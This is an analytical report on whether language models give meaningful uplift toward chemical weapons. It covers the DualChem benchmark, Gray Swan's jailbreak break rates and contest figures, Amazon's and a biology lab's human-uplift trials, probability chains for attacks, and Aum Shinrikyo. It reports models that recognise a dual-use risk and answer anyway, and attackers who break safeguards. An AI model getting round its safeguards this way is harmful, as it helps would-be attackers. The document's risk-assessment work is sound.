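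Scale developed the benchmark with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body that began as the AI Safety Institute. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Government specialists also advised on the scope of the questions and how to classify them.

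Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. This avoids WMDP's main weakness, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. They have to rely on Scale, which builds evaluations for companies and governments and told FedScoop that it could do the same in other fields.

Scale tested more than 30 models on DualChem. They answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best model reached about 67 per cent. DualChem can therefore still measure progress that WMDP-Chemistry would miss. The scores on the two tests aren't otherwise comparable, because the questions differ and refusals may have affected the scores differently. For example, if DualChem counts refusals as wrong, a model that scored 50 per cent and refused 10 per cent of the questions would have answered about 56 per cent of the rest correctly.

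### What the model added for chemistry graduates

Scale also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. The table sets their results beside those of the models.

| Who answered | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Chemistry graduates without a model | 32% |
| Chemistry graduates with a model | 48% |
| Average model alone | 50% |
| Best models alone | 67% |

The graduates gained about 16 points, or about 50% more correct answers. This is more direct evidence about misuse than any model's score because it shows what people could do with the help they received. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people took part, which model they used, how Scale graded their answers and what the unaided group could consult, none of which Sehwag gives in the announcement.

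Testing more people makes the estimate of the gain much more precise. If individual scores typically vary by 12 points around their group's average, the 95 per cent interval for the gain would run from about 5 to 27 points with 10 people in each group, and from about 13 to 19 with 100.

The sources available to the unaided group matter just as much. If its members had to work from memory, some of the 16-point gain would come simply from being able to look things up, and the model's uplift would be smaller than the gain. Larger studies in biology have compared people who have a model with people who have the internet.

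The graduates with a model scored no higher than the average model did alone. That is surprising, because they brought some knowledge of their own. Suppose a graduate knows 32 per cent of the answers, the model gets 50 per cent right, and the two are equally likely to succeed on any question. If the graduate could always tell which of them was right, together they would score:

**1 − (0.68 × 0.50) = 0.66**

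Real people would score below 66 per cent, because they can't always recognise a good answer and the model tends to get the same questions wrong as they do. But anyone who copied an average model's answers would have scored about 50 per cent. The graduates may have used a weaker model, asked it poor questions or rejected good advice. If they had one of the best models, they scored nearly 20 points less than it could have scored alone.

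*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* reports a similar pattern in biology, where models alone often did better than the people they were helping. In both fields, a benchmark score may overstate what an ordinary user achieves with a model. The gap could also narrow if people became better at using the models, even if the models themselves did not improve.

Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much help a novice could get. People with chemistry degrees are novices only compared with specialists. Someone with no training would presumably have scored lower without a model and so had more room to improve, but might also have been less able to follow the model's answers or spot its errors. The result can't show which effect would be larger.

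### Recognising a risk and answering anyway

Sehwag reports that models often identified a question as dual-use and then gave a substantive answer. Across the models, recognising a risk was only weakly linked to refusing. Sehwag told FedScoop that this finding surprised her most.

On its own, the finding is less alarming than it sounds. The experts wrote every question to have a possible legitimate purpose, so a model that recognises this has understood the question correctly. A model that refused whenever it saw that an answer could be misused would be of little use to chemists. A human expert asked the same question by a stranger might also see the risk and decide to answer.

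Stronger evidence comes from how the models treated questions of different seriousness. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team did not find the expected relationship, in which models refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low, and less often in the reverse case. Refusal rates alone cannot show whether a model follows this pattern. Two models could each refuse 20 questions in 100, but one might refuse mostly the questions that experts consider most serious, while the other refuses at random and obstructs harmless and dangerous work equally.

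Scale also asked the models to rate how serious a question was. The models' ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts, even though the team gave them examples that experts had labelled as benign or harmful. Sehwag concludes that models can detect that a subject is sensitive without being able to identify what makes a question dangerous.

That conclusion depends on how well the experts agreed with one another, which Sehwag does not report. If two chemists often gave the same question very different ratings, no model could match both, and the weak agreement between models and experts would partly reflect the difficulty of the judgement. If the chemists were nearly unanimous, the weak agreement would be due to the models' errors. Either way, developers can't rely on a model's own assessment of risk to decide which dual-use questions it should answer.

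### Safeguards under deliberate attack

DualChem's questions contain no attempt to trick a model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers the opposite case, in which testers try to make a model give help with chemical weapons that it should refuse. Gray Swan has tested 54 models in this way and keeps its test material private. The result is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards, so a lower figure is better. For three models that it reported on in November 2026, the rates were:

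| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models resisted the chemical attacks slightly better than the biological ones. The chemical rate for Gemini 4 Neon was about four times that for GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the newest models from large developers differ considerably.

The risk from a persistent user is higher than the rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one break in ten attempts would be about 13 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance could be lower, because an approach that has failed once may keep failing, and a developer may notice the pattern and close the account. It could be higher if the user learns from each failure.

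Attackers' skill matters too, as shown by a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, although its overall figures are not specific to chemistry. Participants made 5.7 million attempts to break the models, and 2.8 per cent succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The average success rate therefore doesn't represent the typical participant, who never broke a model, or the most successful ones.

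Breaking a model's safeguards helps an attacker only if the model then answers correctly. If a model answers 80 per cent of dangerous questions correctly and its safeguards break in 2 per cent of attempts, an attacker would get a correct answer in about 1.6 per cent of attempts, assuming that breaking the safeguards doesn't affect the quality of the answers. With a second model that has 50 per cent accuracy and a break rate of 6 per cent, the attacker would get a correct answer in 3 per cent of attempts, almost twice as often, even though the model is much less accurate.

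## Controlled studies of people working with a model

The chemistry graduates in Scale's study scored lower with a model's help than the best models scored alone. A model's ability is different from its usefulness to a person, which only studies of people can measure. Such studies are slow and expensive, so few exist. Two of the largest are a 2026 study at Amazon, which had a chemical arm, and a trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Both found less uplift than the models' test scores might suggest, but neither rules out uplift.

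### Compared with what?

A study of uplift needs a comparison group because some people who complete tasks with a model might have succeeded without it. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, so that differences in skill or motivation arise only by chance. The measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use.

| What the comparison group may use | Its result | Result with the model | Uplift in points |
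|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 25% | 60% | 35 |
| The internet | 45% | 60% | 15 |
| The internet and an older open-weight model | 57% | 60% | 3 |

To learn how much AI has added to the danger, a government needs to compare people using a model with people using only the internet. A developer deciding whether to release another model may prefer to compare it with an older one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes the developer's approach for biological weapons. Its human trial found no gain over a comparable open model, and the report rates the added risk as immaterial.

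A comparison group without AI is becoming harder to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI answers, so participants assigned to work without AI may get its help anyway. Participants may also deliberately use AI against the rules, especially if they can earn a bonus for doing well. Either problem would make the measured uplift too small.

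The choice of participants also affects the result. For the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no scientific training, who they thought could not act on a model's guidance, and people with extensive training, who could manage without it. They argue that including experts would inflate the result. With random assignment it shouldn't, because both groups would contain equally skilled people, and experts with little to gain would lower the average benefit. Experts might, however, gain more than novices. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson says she thinks people with advanced biology degrees may be more likely to benefit. A study of novices can't show whether the same is true of trained chemists.

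Researchers also have to choose what counts as success. AISI found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying one out, and a model can do much of the writing itself, so the gain may be smaller for actual lab work.

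### Amazon's three groups

Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold for CBRN capability that the company considers unacceptable without further protection. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift beyond public tools and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published separate tests for the parts of this definition.

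They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and checked each one's education and experience. Those they selected wrote plans for a fictional attack in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The chemical arm had three groups:

- a crossover group of 45, who wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second;
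- a control group of 47, who wrote a plan without the model;
- a treatment group of 45, who wrote a plan with the model from the start.

This design separates help in creating a plan from help in revising one. To measure the first, Gupta and colleagues compared the treatment group's plans with the 92 plans that the other two groups wrote without the model. To measure the second, they compared each crossover participant's second-day plan with their first-day plan. Someone without a plan might need help getting started, while someone who already has one might use a model to find its weak points. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, which a study of only one kind of help could have missed.

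At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded every plan. The technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete. The operational experts judged the parts that don't depend on science, including the chance that the authorities would intervene. Both groups also estimated how likely the plan was to succeed. None of the experts knew whether the plan's author had used the model, and staff removed any remark that would have revealed this. When two experts differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert graded the plan.

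### A difference that is both real and large

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the difference was both statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce one so large) and at least 10 per cent of the measure's range. That measure had to meet both conditions in both the creation and revision comparisons.

Statistical significance needs special care when a study has many measures. With the usual cut-off, each measure has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the model makes no difference. If a study had 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

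**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64**

Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cut-off by the number of measures. With 20 measures, each would have to meet a cut-off of 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. This makes false alarms rare but real effects easier to miss.

The second condition is practical significance, which requires the difference to be large enough to matter. In a very large study, even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant, so the difference must also be at least 10 per cent of the range. That is 1 point on the 11-point scale and 10 percentage points on a probability from 0 to 100 per cent.

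That minimum works less well for small probabilities. If a model raised a plan's chance of success from 4 to 12 per cent, the gain of 8 points would fall below the minimum. Yet the chance of success would have tripled, and so would the expected harm if the number of attempts and the harm per success stayed the same. A rule based on the ratio would flag this change, but it would also flag a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, which experts can hardly estimate.

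A study of this size could also miss an effect that meets its own definition of material. Suppose that scores for different plans typically vary by 2 points around their average, and that the correction covers 20 measures. The standard error of the difference between 45 plans and 92 plans would be:

**2 × √(1/45 + 1/92) ≈ 0.36 points**

The observed difference would then have to be at least about 1.1 points to pass the corrected test. If the model's true effect were 1 point, the result would pass that test only about two times in five, and it would still have to pass the revision comparison. The rule is therefore better at preventing false alarms than at showing that a model is harmless.

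### The chemical result

The chemical arm did not meet the rule for material uplift, although it exceeded several of the study's other thresholds.

| What the study assessed | Threshold | Chemical result |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over the internet | Both conditions, in both comparisons | Not met |
| Assisted plans with expert-level instruction | 10% | 69% |
| Assisted plans with interactive technical instruction | 70% | 97.8% |
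| Estimated chance of releasing the agent as intended | 55% | 11% |
| Estimated chance of at least 100 casualties | 3% | 11% |

The expert-level rating is demanding. On the four-step scale, Gupta and colleagues placed the equivalent of a PhD student one step below it. The measure of interactive instruction is much cruder, since it only checks whether the model's replies contain certain instructional and technical words.

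By the study's measures, the model did not improve the scientific quality of the chemical plans, whether participants were creating or revising them, but operational scores rose when participants revised their plans. Gupta and colleagues describe this rise as uplift in one passage and as approaching the material threshold in another. Either way, the rise does not meet the rule, because there was no matching gain when participants created plans.

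Only the radiological arm met the rule. Its share of expert-level instruction was almost identical to that of the chemical arm:

| Field | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters to reduce the help it gave with radiological plans. In a follow-up test, the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

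### Expert instruction without material uplift

The 69 per cent figure is compatible with the finding of no material uplift because only the latter compares plans made with and without a model. For the 69 per cent figure, experts rated the instruction in the assisted plans alone. If people can already find sound chemistry in textbooks or online, a model may give them excellent instruction without improving their plans. Ratings were similar in the chemical and radiological arms, which shows that the quality of instruction reveals little about uplift.

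Participants also had to recognise good advice and use it. A plan might include an expert explanation of one stage and a serious mistake at another. The technical experts rated much of the instruction highly but gave the assisted chemical plans, on average, only an 11 per cent chance of release.

Operational scores may have risen because language models are good at general planning, such as finding gaps in a schedule, which doesn't depend on knowing chemistry. If so, a chemistry benchmark would not have predicted the gain. But the crossover group also had more time. Its members spent six hours on their plans on the first day and up to four more on the second, and no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra hours or a night's sleep.

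Requiring uplift in both comparisons guards against this problem, since the extra time could affect only one of them. However, a model that helped people revise plans but not create them would not meet this requirement, even if its effect was large. Real attackers can spend weeks on a plan and revise it many times, so help with revision may matter more to them than it did in the study.

The casualty result is less alarming than it looks. Gupta and colleagues based the 3 per cent threshold on a database of 387 past chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used the agent in 214 cases, and 11 of those caused at least 100 casualties. Many of the other plots may never have been meant to cause that many, whereas every plan in the study was. The threshold also applies only to plans made with the model's help, so exceeding it doesn't show that the model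 made them more dangerous.

The experts' estimates are hard to reconcile with that record. The technical experts put the chance of release and the chance of mass casualties both at 11 per cent, which would mean that nearly every release causes mass casualties. In the database, about 5 per cent of releases succeeded on a large scale. The plans' aims may justify the experts' estimates, but the comparison shows how uncertain such estimates are.

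Scale's finding that a model helped chemistry graduates answer more questions doesn't contradict Amazon's chemical result. Answering separate questions is a different task from writing a plan, and the two studies may have used models of very different ability.

### How much weight the Amazon study can bear

Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success can't be checked. Blinding keeps the experts from favouring one group, but it can't correct an error that affects every plan, such as underestimating how often laboratory work fails. Two experts' estimates could also differ by up to 29 percentage points without triggering a further opinion, which is a wide margin when the average estimate is 11 per cent.

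Gupta and colleagues tested a single pre-release model before Amazon added further protections, so their results apply only to that version. They did not tell participants which model it was. They warn that others will need to recalibrate the thresholds as models improve.

The published numbers also don't fully agree. The paper reports 527 participants, or "red teams", but the groups it lists add up to 531. It reports 67 experts, but its separate counts of 46 technical and 32 operational experts add up to 78. Double counting probably explains the second gap, since the paper says the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people and lists 11 in each field. Counting these 11 once would give exactly 67. The difference of four participants has no similar explanation, but it is too small to change the main result.

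### Novices in a biology laboratory

In a laboratory trial, researchers don't have to guess whether a written plan would work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

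The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. Staff blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet group. Four of that group's 76 members later reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using models, but no protocol. Participants had to find out what to do, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

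| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew and maintained human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people with good attendance | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Slightly fewer people with models completed them than people without, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

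The models' best result was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference had a p-value of 0.025, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for the four separate tasks would lower the cut-off to 0.0125, which the result would not have met. Comparing only people with good attendance can also undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because a model might affect who gives up.

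### Why so few successes leave so much doubt

With only nine people completing the core tasks, the trial could say little about the size of the effect. The risk ratio divides one group's success rate by the other's:

**risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79**

The point estimate is that models reduced the chance of success by about a fifth. But if two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.18, a small benefit from using a model. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

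Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, far more than did. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17 per cent, would have gone undetected roughly a quarter of the time.

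Hong and colleagues combined results from all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A higher share of people with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial gives little support to claims that models from mid-2025 provide a very large one.

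An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had the same problem to a greater degree. It had ten participants, and one more person succeeded with a model than with the internet alone. With groups that small, one person's unusually good or bad performance could account for the whole difference.

The main result still surprised people who study these risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent respectively, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

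Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a larger effect would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that models increased completion fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The estimated risk would rise proportionally less than completion, evidently because the forecasters thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

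### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known how to use the models effectively or when to distrust them. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. The model group's opinion of AI fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

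Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced plausible but incorrect answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this idea on DNA assembly. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting the bench work, and they could do this entirely on a computer.

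The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to explain most of the failures. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench therefore looks quite different:

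**original count: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%**

**revised count: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%**

The revised figure probably overstates how well the typical novice would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It still shows that many participants failed before their practical skill was tested. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If they are right, a new trial could find more uplift even with novices who are no more skilled.

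### What carries over to chemistry

The exact results of the biology trial don't apply to chemistry. Growing cells and assembling DNA require different skills from running a chemical reaction and purifying the product, and nobody knows what share of novices would succeed at a comparable chemical task. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure how hard they are to obtain.

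The reasons that good benchmark scores did not lead to success also apply to chemistry. A novice chemist would have trouble describing a problem, judging an answer and performing an unfamiliar technique. Wrong advice is also a problem, since the models tested on *onepot-Bench 0* were poor at predicting whether reactions would work. Better models might remove many of these errors and still leave the novice to do the practical work. Their effect on success would then depend on how many attempts currently fail for each reason, which a trial in a chemistry laboratory could help to show.

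No controlled trial focused on chemistry appears to have been published by November 2026. Of the ten earlier studies with human participants that Gupta and colleagues list, nine were wholly or mainly about biology. The tenth, a mixed CBRN study by Anthropic with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a human trial for biological weapons, but only the WMDP-Chemistry benchmark for chemical weapons.

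Cost alone doesn't explain the gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the cost of the biology trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. METR considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle, since the trial took four people more than a year. Large trials are also possible in other fields. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that AISI commissioned, with 157 participants.

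Timing is a harder problem. Four new leading models appeared while the biology trial was under way, and a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each new model. A chemistry trial could check tests such as ChemIQ or DualChem in the same way if its participants used models with known scores on them.

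A controlled study would have to use a harmless procedure, and the choice of procedure would largely determine how many people it needed. If 20 per cent of novices could complete the task without a model, the study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 40 per cent. If only 5 per cent could, it would need about 430 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling to 10 per cent. Before starting, organisers would therefore need a good estimate of the share of novices who succeed without a model. Hong and colleagues piloted their tasks, but novices found them much harder than the pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. The researchers think future trials may need larger pilot studies or more time for participants to finish.

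## The steps between a written plan and real harm

The novices in the biology trial had a laboratory, materials and eight weeks, but only nine of the 153 completed the core tasks. Someone planning a chemical attack would start with less. They would have to obtain the materials, do the chemistry, make enough of the product, avoid poisoning themselves, release it and stay undetected throughout. Chemistry benchmarks test the knowledge behind one or two of these steps, so how much a higher score adds to the risk depends on how hard the other steps are.

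### Obstacles that a score leaves out

Benchmark questions usually assume a stocked laboratory. In practice, a buyer may face export controls, licence requirements and suppliers who ask what an order is for. A written test can cover practical skill only as far as someone can put that skill into words.

Scaling up a reaction is difficult even for someone who knows the chemistry. If every dimension of a vessel doubles, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so each litre loses heat more slowly. Chemical engineers spend much of their training on such problems, but general chemistry tests rarely cover them. The maker must also stay safe, and a more toxic product leaves less room for the small mistakes from which students normally learn.

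Release depends on conditions that an attacker can't fully control or rehearse. At every step, an odd purchase, an injury or a worried acquaintance can bring in the police, and a longer project gives them more opportunities to detect it.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no meaningful added risk in biology from the language models of its time. That finding is now old, but the paper's call for better models of the link between information and harm still applies.

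### A chain of chances

The simplest such model multiplies the chances of getting through each step:

**chance of overall success = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at the last step**

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the biological problem in this way. Its six parameters run from the number of people with the resources and intent, through technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. A chemical version can leave out the epidemic. Here is one with five steps and invented chances:

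| Step | Chance of success | Overall chance if this step were certain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.0018 | 2 times |
| Obtaining materials | 0.2 | 0.0045 | 5 times |
| Making a small amount | 0.1 | 0.009 | 10 times |
| Scaling up safely | 0.3 | 0.003 | 3.3 times |
| Release without detection | 0.3 | 0.003 | 3.3 times |

With no improvement at any step, the overall chance is:

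**0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009**

That is about one attempt in 1,100. A model that made every plan perfect would at most double this probability, while one that made small-scale production certain would multiply it by ten. The inputs are invented, so the absolute figure means nothing. Amazon's technical experts estimated an 11 per cent chance of release for the assisted chemical plans they graded, which is more than a hundred times as high.

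Production matters most in this example because it has the most room for improvement. Doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the overall chance of harm. If a model raised the chance of production from 0.1 to only 0.15, that would add less to the overall chance than perfecting the plan would. A risk assessor therefore needs to know both how weak each step is and how far a model can strengthen it.

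Modest help at every step can raise the overall chance of success more than excellent help at a single step. If a model made success 1.5 times as likely at each of the five steps, the overall chance would rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A general-purpose assistant might come closer to helping modestly at every step than to perfecting one, and a chemistry benchmark would measure only part of the effect.

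### Linked steps, second tries and newcomers

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each chance applies to the people who have passed the earlier steps. Averages for all would-be attackers can mislead, because the same few people tend to do well at several steps. Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled and has a 0.9 chance at each of two steps, while the others have a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance at either step is 0.18, and multiplying the averages gives 0.03. The true figure is much higher:

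**(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.09**

The 10% of attackers who are skilled account for 90% of the successes. A study of typical novices could therefore miss most of the danger, even if it measured every step correctly.

An attacker can also try again after a failure. If he has a 0.1 chance of making a small amount on each try, and the tries are independent, his chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is about 0.65. In the five-step chain, this alone would raise the overall chance from 0.0009 to nearly 0.006. But each try uses up materials and carries some danger of injury or discovery. If every try has a 0.1 chance of success and an equal chance of ending the project for good, his chance of ever succeeding at this step is at most 0.5, however long he continues.

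Persistence also changes how much a model's advice helps. If better advice raises the chance of success per try from 0.1 to 0.2, someone who tries once becomes twice as likely to succeed, but for someone who can make ten independent tries, the chance of succeeding at least once rises only from 0.65 to 0.89. The advice would mainly save persistent attackers time and materials, which still matters if they would otherwise run out of either.

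Easier planning may also attract people who would otherwise never have started, and they may be less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If 100 attackers each have a 0.0009 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.09. Adding 200 newcomers with a 0.0003 chance each raises it to 0.15, so three times as many attempts produce about 1.7 times as many expected successes. The additional failures could still injure people, and would also give the police more cases to find.

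### What Aum Shinrikyo's chemists could do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, is the main historical case of a non-state group with money and trained chemists. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited science graduates. An early attempt on a chosen target failed and contaminated the sect's own operators. A later attack, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killed seven people. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

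*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the sect's chemical and biological programmes with help from insiders. The study's summary, reprinted by Lawfare, says the biological programme failed but the chemical one was even more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested. At the report's launch, Danzig explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas people with appropriate training find chemical agents familiar and can follow the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

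The words "appropriately trained" matter because Danzig was comparing chemists with biologists, and chemists bring years of practice to a written method. His remark suggests that practical skill was a smaller obstacle for Aum's chemists than for its biologists, but it is little evidence about how someone with no training would fare.

Aum's chemists had solved much of the production problem in the five-step chain, but the attacks killed far fewer people than the sect could have hoped, so the later steps evidently remained hard. The organisation also hindered its own efforts. Lawfare quotes a description of such cults as so secretive and hierarchical that they sometimes fail to use materials they could easily get. According to the same description, they botch repeated attempts but keep trying until they succeed, a pattern that a calculation based on a single attempt leaves out.

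This history can be read as reassuring, because so much money and talent led to only about 20 deaths, or as a near miss by a group that overcame most of the obstacles. A language model would probably have added little to what Aum's chemists knew. It might add more for a group without chemists, but that group would still lack Aum's money, premises and staff.

### How rarely attempts kill

A single case can't give a success rate, so researchers have collected many. The *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, lists 517 ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts and plots from 1990 to 2016. According to *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents, 224 of these involved actual use.

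*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the centre's later database, which runs to 2024. Chemical agents feature in 77 per cent of all its events and 83.5 per cent of the attacks and attempted attacks.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All events, including plots | 593 | – |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 48% |
| Attacks in which the agent is known to have killed someone | 65 | 23% |

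Binder gives the last share as 31.3 per cent, but 65 of 284 is 23 per cent. For a further 28 attacks, there is too little public information to establish the number of deaths. If all 28 killed someone, the share would be about 33 per cent.

The agents killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about two per attack or attempt, but the harm was uneven. Binder counts at least 5,845 injuries, and the Tokyo attack alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of them if he and Zanders define an injury in the same way. A base rate built from such data is a fairly good estimate of how often small attacks occur but a poor guide to the largest ones.

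The rates are hard to interpret for several reasons. Plots that collapse before anyone notices never enter a database, so the true share that end in deaths is probably lower. On the other hand, not every attacker wanted to kill. All 22 recorded events involving anti-abortion activists reached an attack, compared with 2 of 22 involving right-wing actors, probably because the activists chose something easier to do rather than because they were better chemists.

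The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. This decline is weak evidence about AI's effect, because the data collection ended in June 2024, when models were only beginning to match experts on AISI's tests. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, warned against exaggerating the threat, but also thought that technology that makes weapons easier to acquire could increase it.

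At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable place to work than terrorist cells. The same advice from a model would do far more damage in the hands of a group that had already overcome the other obstacles. If the advice doubled the chance of success, it would add 0.05 for a group that started at 0.05, but only 0.0009 for one that started at 0.0009.

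Nicolò Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, attributes the low casualties of past chemical and biological attacks mainly to the specialised knowledge needed to turn an agent into an effective weapon. A language model may be able to supply that knowledge if it can be written down, and much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is about whether it can be.

### Why practice may still be a barrier

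The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and from Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on know-how that researchers pass on through shared practice. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on biology, describes laboratory skill as partly muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from mentors rather than by reading more instructions.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, makes the fullest case that this barrier remains. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet biological weapons programme. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed, but its staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the method to the site took three more years, and the whole effort took five.

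She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know that one of their habits is essential. Some exists only in a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A model might put a technician's tips into words, but it could not give a lone user a team's shared experience. A beginner also cannot easily tell when the model's advice is wrong.

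Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to judging a technology by its effect on the first stage of a weapons programme. Each later stage needs different skills, and someone has to make the results fit together. Secrecy makes this harder, because the precautions that hide a programme also stop its members from learning from one another.

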